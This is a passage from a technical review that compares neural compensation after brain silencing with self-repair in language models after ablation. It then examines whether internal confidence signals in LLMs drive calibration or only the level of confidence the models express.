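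A test like this can also rule out a proposed substitute. *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion* reports on seven monkeys that had regained some use of a hand after damage to motor cortex. Temporarily silencing dorsal premotor cortex impaired the recovered skill in five of them, though one of the five was impaired on only part of the task. Silencing ventral premotor cortex clearly impaired it in only one. Results were unclear in the two monkeys with the largest lesions because they had little recovered skill to lose.

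The evidence for a substitute is weaker in the experiments on LIP and MT, as the table shows.

| Silenced area | Time over which the effect faded | Proposed substitute | Result of silencing the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT in monkeys | Tenths of a second within a trial; 10–40 minutes within a session | Other MT neurons or other visual areas | Not tested |
| LIP in monkeys | A few hundred trials; several sessions | The rest of LIP, LIP on the other side, or frontal areas | Not tested |
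| Premotor cortex in mice | Within the wait before the response | The other hemisphere | The choice signal did not recover |
| Eye-movement cortex in mice | About six days | The other hemisphere | The deficit returned |

How quickly the brain compensates matters for designing experiments. Fast silencing with light avoids days of relearning, but it can still miss an effect that disappears within half a second. Muscimol acts more slowly, and some compensation may already have happened if an experimenter waits for it to spread before testing the animal.

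Compensation can also mislead in experiments with positive results, because many of them rely on a null result as well. In Lak and colleagues' rats, the unchanged accuracy suggested that orbitofrontal cortex has a separate role in confidence. If another area had compensated for a loss of accuracy, or an early loss had faded during the session, choice and confidence would be less separate than they appear. Comparing accuracy in the first 100 trials after each injection with accuracy later on would test for an early loss. Without such evidence, compensation remains possible, but the unchanged accuracy still counts in favour of a separate role.

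## Self-repair in language models and how far it resembles neural compensation

A language model can also keep giving the same answer after researchers remove a component that was helping to produce it. Because of this self-repair, a small effect from ablating a component is as ambiguous as a small effect from silencing part of a brain.

### The gap between direct and total effect

Self-repair is easier to measure than compensation, because researchers can record what every later component contributes before and after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, did this for attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They ablated the head and compared the change in its direct effect, $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$, with the change in the logit:

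$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it removes this contribution, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2 in total, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the loss.

The total effect could also be larger than the direct effect, because later components may depend on the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) expected this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, but they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts.

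### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model reads about Mary and John and has to predict "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found attention heads, which they called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads took over the copying. The researchers also found heads that lower the right name's logit, and speculated that these help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

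*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how well the backups work. Removing three name movers lowered the gap between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of response in factual recall, with prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated whole attention layers by swapping in activity from other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its severed heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

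Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause. The Chinchilla model had no dropout in its training, so self-repair doesn't require it.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that could hide an ablation completely. Let a component $x$ normally copy the input $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where

$$f = -x \;\;\text{(erasure)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}\;\;\text{(self-repair)}.$$

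Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, so the total effect is zero in each case and can't distinguish them. With erasure, $y$ was already zero because a later component cancelled $x$, whereas with self-repair, $y$ stays at $u$ because a substitute becomes active when $x$ is set to zero. The main dispute about self-repair is which of these two cases real models resemble.

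### Three sources of repair

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They found self-repair in many late heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it restored almost nothing, while on others it restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, the same divisor that entropy neurons act on. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head with no later components to respond,

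$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is −0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide.

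Another part came from neurons that normally erase what a head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head leaves the neuron nothing to erase, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

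The third source is more speculative. Each layer may correct errors that remain in the residual stream's running estimate of the answer. If a name mover is missing, a later head that can copy the name would then do so. Rushing and Nanda supported this idea by finding that backup heads start copying names when they receive the input that name movers normally read. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

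### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated signal in the intact model. On this account, removing the signal releases their opposition, and the model recruits no new components.

Their main experiments used statements that a model had to judge true or false. Each statement $x$ had a partner $x'$ with the opposite answer, and the two differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried much of the verdict. Let $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ be a core neuron's activity on the two statements, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The researchers set the neuron to

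$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ measures how much of the true-or-false signal remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activity, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activity of the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it sits halfway, with no signal either way. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the dose that any other replacement value $v$ amounts to:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

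Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, while on another pair it is 4.2 and 3.8. Its average over the whole dataset is 4.5. Ablating it on the true statement of each pair then gives these doses:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Dose, pair with a strong signal | Dose, pair with a weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
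| Resample, from an input with activity 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 |

Zero ablation, which is meant to remove the signal, here reverses it and makes it stronger than it ever is naturally. Mean ablation nearly removes the signal in the first pair but makes it 2.5 times as strong in the second. The experimenter chose none of these doses. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, the doses produced by mean ablation averaged close to zero but reached magnitudes as high as 5.1.

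### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. They replaced the unit's activity with its activity on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. For the partner run, they moved the core the same distance from the midpoint on the other side. A positive contribution $E_r$ means that the unit supports the correct verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, they found that

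$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the unit's response to the core's signal. They call a unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ a relay.

Take a counterweight with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$:

| Dose $\lambda$ | Core's signal | Contribution $0.5 - 2\lambda$ |
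|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −1.5 |
| 0 | Removed | 0.5 |
| −1 | Reversed | 2.5 |

The unit follows the same rule in every row, and its contribution changes only because its input does. To an experimenter who compared only the first two rows, it would look like a backup that had switched on, because it hindered the correct verdict in the intact model and helped it after the ablation. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B behaved much like this unit. On true statements, it lowered the margin by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 when the core's signal was reversed.

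Intermediate doses make the two accounts testable. A backup that switches on only when the core fails should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level, and more after that, whereas a counterweight should respond to every reduction in the signal.

### The evidence for standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Reversing the core removed 53–57% of each model's total effect on the verdict. They used only the weights to choose the later units, selecting those whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". Of 81 such units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

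They fitted each line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. The match between a unit's input weights and the core's output also predicted the size of the unit's slope, but not its sign. The same units responded in the models before assistant training.

The researchers applied the same test to the name task in GPT-2 Small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all with negative slopes. The researchers list five of these as backup heads.

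This is good evidence that many units respond gradually, but weaker evidence that they respond in a straight line. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might have predicted the responses, and a quadratic curve predicted them more accurately than a line. The responses levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, so the law doesn't cover the extreme doses that ordinary ablations can produce. Replacing one of the name movers with its average put 40% of the pairs outside the range where the law holds.

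The main task was also a true-or-false verdict, read at a single token. The margin between "true" and "false" is closely related to log-probability confidence in the verdict, but Ahmad and colleagues kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. Without wrong verdicts, their results can't show whether counterweights help keep confidence in line with accuracy.

### Release and recruitment

Gong and colleagues interpret the backup heads differently, as components that become important only when the primary ones fail. They scored each head by how much its effect grows after the name movers are gone:

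$$\text{score} = \text{effect of ablating the head without name movers} - \text{effect with them}.$$

Ranking heads this way separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of these name movers.

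These results are compatible with a straight line. Any supporting unit with a negative slope contributes more after the core is removed, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers. The backups were already contributing 0.57 before the removal. A head with a negative slope can still support the right name throughout. For example, a head with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ contributes 0.5 normally and 1 once the core's signal is gone. For such a head, the choice between "release" and "recruitment" is mostly a matter of wording.

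Researchers disagree about whether some units do nothing until an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such units, and their method may be poorly suited to finding them. When they change a name mover's dose, the head still writes something about the names, whereas a head set to zero writes nothing. A backup that responds to missing output might therefore stay inactive in their experiment.

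The sizes of the effects hint at this. Judging by their slopes, the five backup heads would contribute about 0.3 more in total if the core's signal were removed, whereas Gong and colleagues found a rise of 1.1 for eight backups. The comparison is rough because the two groups measured contributions differently and ablated different sets of heads.

An exact accounting of the repair suggests that both processes occur. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair after an ablation into three parts:

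$$D - H = R + B + N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. $R$ is the effect of release, in which heads already known to suppress the right name suppress it less. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97 logits, of which $R$ supplied 0.32 and $B$ supplied 0.51. Release therefore explains about a third of the repair here, and may explain more, because $B$ could include neurons that also suppressed the name less after the ablation.

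### Conflicting estimates for normalisation

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30% of self-repair, while Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked. Gupta and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 XL imply that normalisation contributes about 0.14 logits, or 14% of the repair. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisor fixed in GPT-2 Small, the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

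Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of a single token and gave their figure as a share of the ablated head's direct effect. Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between two logits, which is usually smaller than the logits, so rescaling changes it less. In the earlier example, a 2% rescaling added 0.30 to a logit of 15, but it would add only 0.09 to a gap of 4.5. Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of three individual units, which leaves out the growth of all the other logits.

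The interventions also differed. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector. Swapping in an opposite value doesn't always do so, and large doses can lengthen the vector. Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate doesn't carry over to deletion, so someone who ablates a confidence signal should still expect normalisation to hide part of the effect.

### Less repair in larger models

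Self-repair may be a smaller problem in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. For each, they estimated how the margin changes when ablation removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution to the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, more than recovered the loss, ending 0.05 logits above its normal margin. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits.

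One reason is that the larger model had less suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally subtracted 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model. But backup heads still mattered in the largest model. In an experiment that removed about 0.85 logits, preventing selected backup heads from responding raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88.

This result covers only one task, and model size can't be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model. Still, it means researchers can't assume a fixed amount of self-repair when interpreting an ablation in a model such as Gemma 3 27B.

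### How closely this resembles the brain

| Recovery in the brain | Nearest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The intact hemisphere restores a planned movement before the response | Later layers offset an ablation within one run | The silenced neurons regain their signal; an ablated component doesn't |
| Two areas each carry enough information for the task | Two heads or tokens carry overlapping information | Ablating both is much easier in a model |
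| A deficit fades over hundreds of trials | None in an ordinary run | The weights stay fixed, and each run starts afresh |
| An animal recovers after a permanent lesion | Retraining with the component missing | Some animals recover without practice |
| An area stops working until its neurons adjust to lost input | Ablation puts later layers in an unnatural state | The model stays that way unless someone retrains it |

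The closest matches are fast compensation and standing redundancy, because a transformer's weights stay fixed while it runs.

For the same reason, self-repair doesn't improve with repetition, as performance did in the monkeys whose bias faded over several hundred trials after researchers silenced LIP. A model run on 500 separate prompts with the same component ablated is no better adapted to the loss on the last prompt than on the first. It might adapt if all 500 questions, with feedback, were in a single prompt, since models can learn from examples in the text they read. The studies of self-repair used separate prompts and didn't test this.

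Retraining a damaged model is closer to recovery from a lasting lesion. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes such an experiment with two small models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2. The researchers permanently removed the neurons that mattered most for recognising names of things such as people and places, and performance collapsed. When they retrained the models, DistilBERT's performance jumped within two passes through the training data and matched or exceeded its original level after eight. The collapse shows that the models' built-in self-repair could not compensate for the loss, though retraining could. The task did not involve confidence, so the experiment does not show whether a model would also relearn a lost confidence signal.

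Brains and models may also have different reasons for compensating. Animals suffer injuries, so a nervous system that can work around damage is useful. Models are never ablated in ordinary use, so McGrath and colleagues found it surprising that they would use parameters to compensate for ablation. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would favor robustness. Standing opposition makes compensation much less surprising, because a component that opposes another can have a different use in the intact model and offset ablations only as a side effect.

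The evidence that a substitute causes the recovery is stronger in models than in animals, where researchers have seldom silenced the supposed substitute after a recovery. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then held the backups at their normal output, which prevented only the change in their activity. The gap between the two names shrank by a further 0.57 logits. Silencing a substitute area in a brain also removes whatever it contributed before the damage.

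Neuroscientists have much less evidence on whether compensation is gradual. Fetsch and colleagues saw a clear shift in behaviour only when they suppressed MT neurons strongly. That could reflect a threshold, but noise might also have hidden a small, gradual effect. To run an experiment like Ahmad and colleagues' in the brain, researchers would need to set the neurons' firing to several precise levels.

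### What self-repair means for confidence signals

If self-repair restores 70% of a confidence signal's direct effect, an ablation that should lower confidence by 10 percentage points will lower it by only 3. An experimenter could easily miss a change that small or conclude that the signal hardly matters. In Kumaran and colleagues' error-detection experiment, ablating the newline mattered only when they also ablated the last answer token, but this isn't clear evidence of self-repair. The two tokens may have carried the same information without either changing when the other was ablated.

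The usual measure of self-repair wouldn't have helped there. A signal at the newline can affect the confidence rating only through attention heads, which carry it to the later token where Gemma writes the rating. Rushing and Nanda's formula would therefore assign it a direct effect of zero, however much Gemma relies on it.

The dose of an ablation also matters for confidence. Replacing a confidence signal with its average changes little on questions where the signal was already near that average. A null result on those questions is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model uses the signal. Measuring the exact dose, as Ahmad and colleagues did, would require matched pairs of inputs, which are hard to construct for confidence.

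Self-repair could also restore a model's answers without restoring its calibration. The answer depends on which option has the highest logit, while log-probability confidence depends on how far ahead that option is. Suppose a model chooses between two options on equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The chosen option's logit is higher by 3 on easy questions and by 1 on hard ones, so the model's confidence is 95% and 73%, which matches its accuracy on each type. The table shows two ways an incomplete repair could leave every answer unchanged.

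| State of the model | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 73% | 84% | 0 points | 0.71 |
| Repair leaves every margin at half its size | 82% | 62% | 84% | 12 points | 0.71 |
| Repair restores only the average margin | 88% | 88% | 84% | 4 points | 0.50 |

In the second row, the model is underconfident, but its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. In the third row, average confidence is close to accuracy, but confidence no longer indicates which answers are right. An experimenter who checked only accuracy would see no effect in either case.

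Existing findings make both outcomes plausible. Repair is usually incomplete, which would shrink margins. It also varies from token to token, so it may scramble the differences in confidence between questions even when it restores the average.

If Wang and colleagues are right that suppressing heads help a model hedge, then a repair that works by releasing their suppression also weakens the model's ability to hedge. The ten-head ablation in GPT-2 XL released 0.32 of the 0.41 logits of suppression that the intact model applies. The model would keep its answer but have little suppression left to limit its confidence when it is wrong.

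This is still an inference, because these studies of self-repair measured logits and margins and did not compare confidence with accuracy before and after the repair. The nearest evidence comes from retraining, where Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Medium with a constant divisor was still less well calibrated than the original after retraining to adapt to the change.

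## Whether confidence signals drive calibration or only the level of expressed confidence

Most steering experiments on confidence shift the model's activations along a direction by the same amount for every question. If average confidence then rises, the direction affects how much confidence the model expresses. But discrimination and any calibration useful for single answers require the model to state more confidence on questions it is more likely to answer correctly, and a uniform shift does not create such differences between questions.

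A simple linear model makes this precise. Suppose a model's stated confidence on question $i$ is

$$c_i = a + b\,s_i + e_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of an internal signal, $b$ is its effect on stated confidence, $a$ is a constant and $e_i$ covers all other influences. If $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(c,y) = b\,\mathrm{cov}(s,y) + \mathrm{cov}(e,y).$$

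The left side is proportional to the gap between average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. The signal contributes to this gap only through the product $b\,\mathrm{cov}(s,y)$. Steering measures $b$, and a probe for correctness measures $\mathrm{cov}(s,y)$. Researchers need evidence of both factors for the same signal, because a habit of sounding sure could have a large $b$ and no relation to correctness, and a signal that tracks correctness closely could have no effect on the confidence the model states. Uniform steering amounts to changing $a$, which doesn't appear in the second equation.

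### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it is right 90% of the time and states a confidence of 0.9. On the other 50 it is right half the time and states 0.5. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the stated confidence but not the answers.

| Change | Confidence on the two halves | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
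| None | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Add 0.1 to every value | 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Replace every value with the mean | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Shuffle the values at random | 0.9 or 0.5 on either half | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Add 0.5, with a ceiling of 1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The AUROC of 0.74 comes from 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 of them, and the two tie in 850.

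Splitting the Brier score shows why it responds to both kinds of damage. If all $n_b$ answers in bin $b$ have the same confidence,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{acc})^2 \;+\; \mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc}).$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted, measures how well the confidence values sort the answers into groups of different accuracy. The third depends only on overall accuracy. The intact model scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.21. Adding 0.1 to every confidence value worsens the score by 0.01, while replacing every value with the mean worsens it by 0.04 because the second term falls to zero.

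If the signal were the only source of differences in confidence, mean ablation would have the effect shown in the third row, and resample ablation would have roughly the effect shown in the fourth. Both remove the same information, but only resampling raises the calibration error. An experimenter who measured only calibration error would therefore miss the effect of a mean ablation.

The last row shows that a strong uniform push can destroy discrimination simply by driving every value to the top of the scale. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), upward steering did reach the top of a 0-to-9 scale in roughly the half of cases that started with the highest confidence.

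Uniform steering can also improve calibration. A model that states 1.0 and 0.6 in this example becomes perfectly calibrated if the experimenter subtracts 0.1 from every stated confidence, but it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Since language models tend to be overconfident, lower calibration error after steering is weak evidence that the signal tracks correctness. A model can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones without being well calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats its fine-tuned model as a classifier rather than a source of calibrated probabilities, because the model gave only two confidence values, 5% and 95%.

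### The same push on every question

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used two probes to study Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the second up to 85%. Their weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

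To build a steering vector, they asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 prompts, most of which told it to be more or less sure of itself. They then subtracted the average activity on low ratings from the average on high ratings of the same question. Comparing ratings within a question keeps its difficulty out of the vector, which is good practice for isolating expressed confidence, but it also leaves out the variation between questions that discrimination depends on.

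Steering with the vector greatly changed Llama's stated confidence. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, its average rating was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward steering and 86% with the strongest upward steering. The paper reports only averages for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether steering changed discrimination. Accuracy could not change, because the model rated its chances without solving the problem. When the model rated its chances and solved the problem in one response, stronger steering lowered its accuracy.

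These pushes were also large, ranging from 25% to 75% of the average length of the residual stream, compared with at most 6% in the Gemma abstention study. The value of $b$ they imply may therefore not hold for the small differences that arise naturally between questions.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, steered how much doubt models expressed in the wording of their answers. They had another model score the doubt in each answer, from a flat "Bournemouth" to "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". To get a steering vector, they took the average activity on questions that drew doubtful answers and subtracted the average on questions that drew assertive ones. Adding the vector made three models express more doubt and subtracting it made them express less, so the steering again changed the level of expressed confidence. A vector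 found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

The steering experiment in *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) establishes only a change in wording. Braun and colleagues started with words that express doubt or certainty and calculated which directions in a middle layer make a model more likely to produce them later. Pushing Qwen3.5-27B along these directions made it hesitate over simple questions. The evidence consists of sample responses from this one model, with no accuracy, calibration error or AUROC reported under steering. Because they defined the directions by their effect on words of doubt, one would expect such words to appear whether or not the model's estimate of being right had changed.

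### A different push on each question

A uniform push can't match confidence to accuracy question by question, so Miao and Ungar also set the push separately for each question. Their accuracy probe gave a target confidence $\hat c_q$ for question $q$. They had already measured the average confidence $g(\alpha)$ that each dose $\alpha$ produced on other questions, so they could choose

$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(\hat c_q).$$

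On MATH, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The paper calls this a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures imply about three- to elevenfold. Brier scores also fell. The paper does not report AUROC. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to average accuracy, would also have produced a low calibration error, so a comparison with that baseline would show how much of the gain came from varying confidence between questions.

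Whatever that share is, the differences came from the probe. The experimenters read accuracy from one direction and wrote it into another, supplying a connection that the model seemed to lack. The result shows that a model can hold useful information about its accuracy, and that its ratings can follow that information when someone routes it to them. The low cosine between the two directions suggests that the model mostly doesn't use the accuracy signal on its own. All the steering was along the verbal-confidence direction, so the effect of steering along the accuracy direction hasn't been measured.

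Ji and colleagues took their target from outside the model's activity. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the entropy across the groups. This semantic uncertainty is high when the answers contradict one another. It was only moderately correlated with the doubt expressed in the answers (0.34 on average in Llama-3.1-8B). When a detector flagged a likely error, they pushed the model towards doubt by

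$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\text{semantic uncertainty} - \text{verbal uncertainty},\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\bigr),$$

with semantic uncertainty rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The lower limit of zero means that the method could add doubt but never remove it.

| Llama-3.1-8B, average over three question sets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong answers, stated confidently | 32.4% | 22.3% |
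| Wrong answers, with doubt expressed | 0% | 3.4% |
| Refusals | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by about ten per 100 questions, but most of them became refusals and only 3.4 became hedged wrong answers. The intervention therefore changed how often the model abstained more than how it worded its answers. It was also selective, removing 6.7 wrong answers for every 2.1 right ones. Uniform steering towards abstention in Gemma had removed more right answers than wrong ones, though the models and questions differed. Average expressed doubt rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on wrong answers and only from 0.17 to 0.20 on right ones, so discrimination between right and wrong answers also improved.

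Part of this benefit came from disturbing the model on questions where it was probably wrong, rather than from the uncertainty direction. In a control, random vectors of the same size, applied to the same flagged questions, produced about three quarters of the reduction in confident errors on TriviaQA and 36–40% on the other two datasets. They hardly changed how much doubt the wrong answers expressed. As in the medical study, the result depended on matching the intervention to the question as well as on the direction.

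### Models trained to report uncertainty

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave the model an incentive to make the connection itself. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state a confidence $p$ after its answer. The reward was $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, which is the same as

$$r = y - (p-y)^2.$$

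The model's reward for each answer was its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus a Brier penalty, the squared difference between its stated confidence $p$ and its correctness. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when the model states its true chance of being right, $p = q$.

Average confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A lower level of confidence can't account for all of this. If the trained model had given every answer a confidence of 0.358, equal to its accuracy, its Brier score would have been 0.230. The training therefore improved discrimination too. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers had been 0.09, and afterwards it was between 0.16 and 0.36, depending on the question set. (The paper also reports that calibration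 error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The starting value is too low, because calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52.)

Another version of the model learned to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. The paper's totals imply that the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from about 46% to 82%, while the share of right answers with one rose from 3% to 36%. Treating the marker as a binary confidence report gives an AUROC of 0.71 before training and 0.73 after. By this measure, the model mostly learned to write the marker more readily. The comparison is rough because the untrained model often failed to give a final answer in the required form.

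Training changes the whole network, so it doesn't reveal which signal produces the reported confidence. Guo and colleagues looked for that signal by patching activity at single positions. Patching the confidence digits had almost no effect, patching the uncertainty marker had some effect, and patching random positions in the reasoning had the largest effect. They infer that the model builds its confidence throughout its reasoning and only reports it at the end, but they call the evidence suggestive.

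The null result for the digits may be uninformative, because the model chooses each digit from its activity at the previous token. If the patch replaced activity at the digit itself, it came too late to change that digit. The larger effect in the reasoning is also ambiguous, because those positions carry the content of the answer too. The patching results measure how much the output changed but don't compare right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the signals affect calibration or discrimination.

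### Similar processing of right and wrong answers

If uncertainty changed how a model works through a question, the change might be visible in the layers before the output. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, looked for such a change in five models without perturbing them. They estimated the probability of each multiple-choice option after every layer with a tuned lens, which is trained to translate intermediate activity into probabilities over the model's vocabulary. The probability of the chosen option jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong.

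Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later than on right ones. By a count of the paper's table, the correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and task, but below 0.3 in about two thirds of them. After the jump, the chosen option also had a lower probability when it was wrong. Log-probability confidence can tell right answers from wrong ones because of this difference in probability, which doesn't require any difference in timing.

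Kim and colleagues used wrong answers as a proxy for uncertainty, which groups confident mistakes with real doubt. The tuned lens also shows only how activity relates to the answer options, so it would miss a verbal-confidence signal in another direction and any adjustment that the last layer makes to the final probabilities. The results are therefore evidence against a general change of processing under uncertainty, but not against a confidence signal.

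### One confidence signal or several

The simplest account is that a model has one confidence variable, which its token probabilities, verbal ratings and abstention all reflect. These outputs could still disagree, because ratings reach a ceiling, abstention depends on a threshold, and each output adds its own noise. Alternatively, partly separate signals may control the three outputs, so that one output can change without the others changing.

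Some evidence suggests that different confidence measures share a source. Kumaran used log-probability confidence and two kinds of verbal rating to predict when four models would abstain. Between 35% and 56% of what the measures explained together was common to more than one of them, but typically about a third was unique to the verbal ratings. For predicting correctness, by contrast, log-probability confidence alone accounted for 42–87% of what the measures explained.

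Kumaran found that the part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities can't account for predicted abstention but hardly predicted correctness. If a single estimate of correctness lay behind all the measures, any part of a verbal rating that predicted abstention through that estimate should also have predicted correctness. A single estimate could produce this result only if the unexplained part were a distortion shared by verbal ratings and abstention, and that distortion would itself be a second signal.

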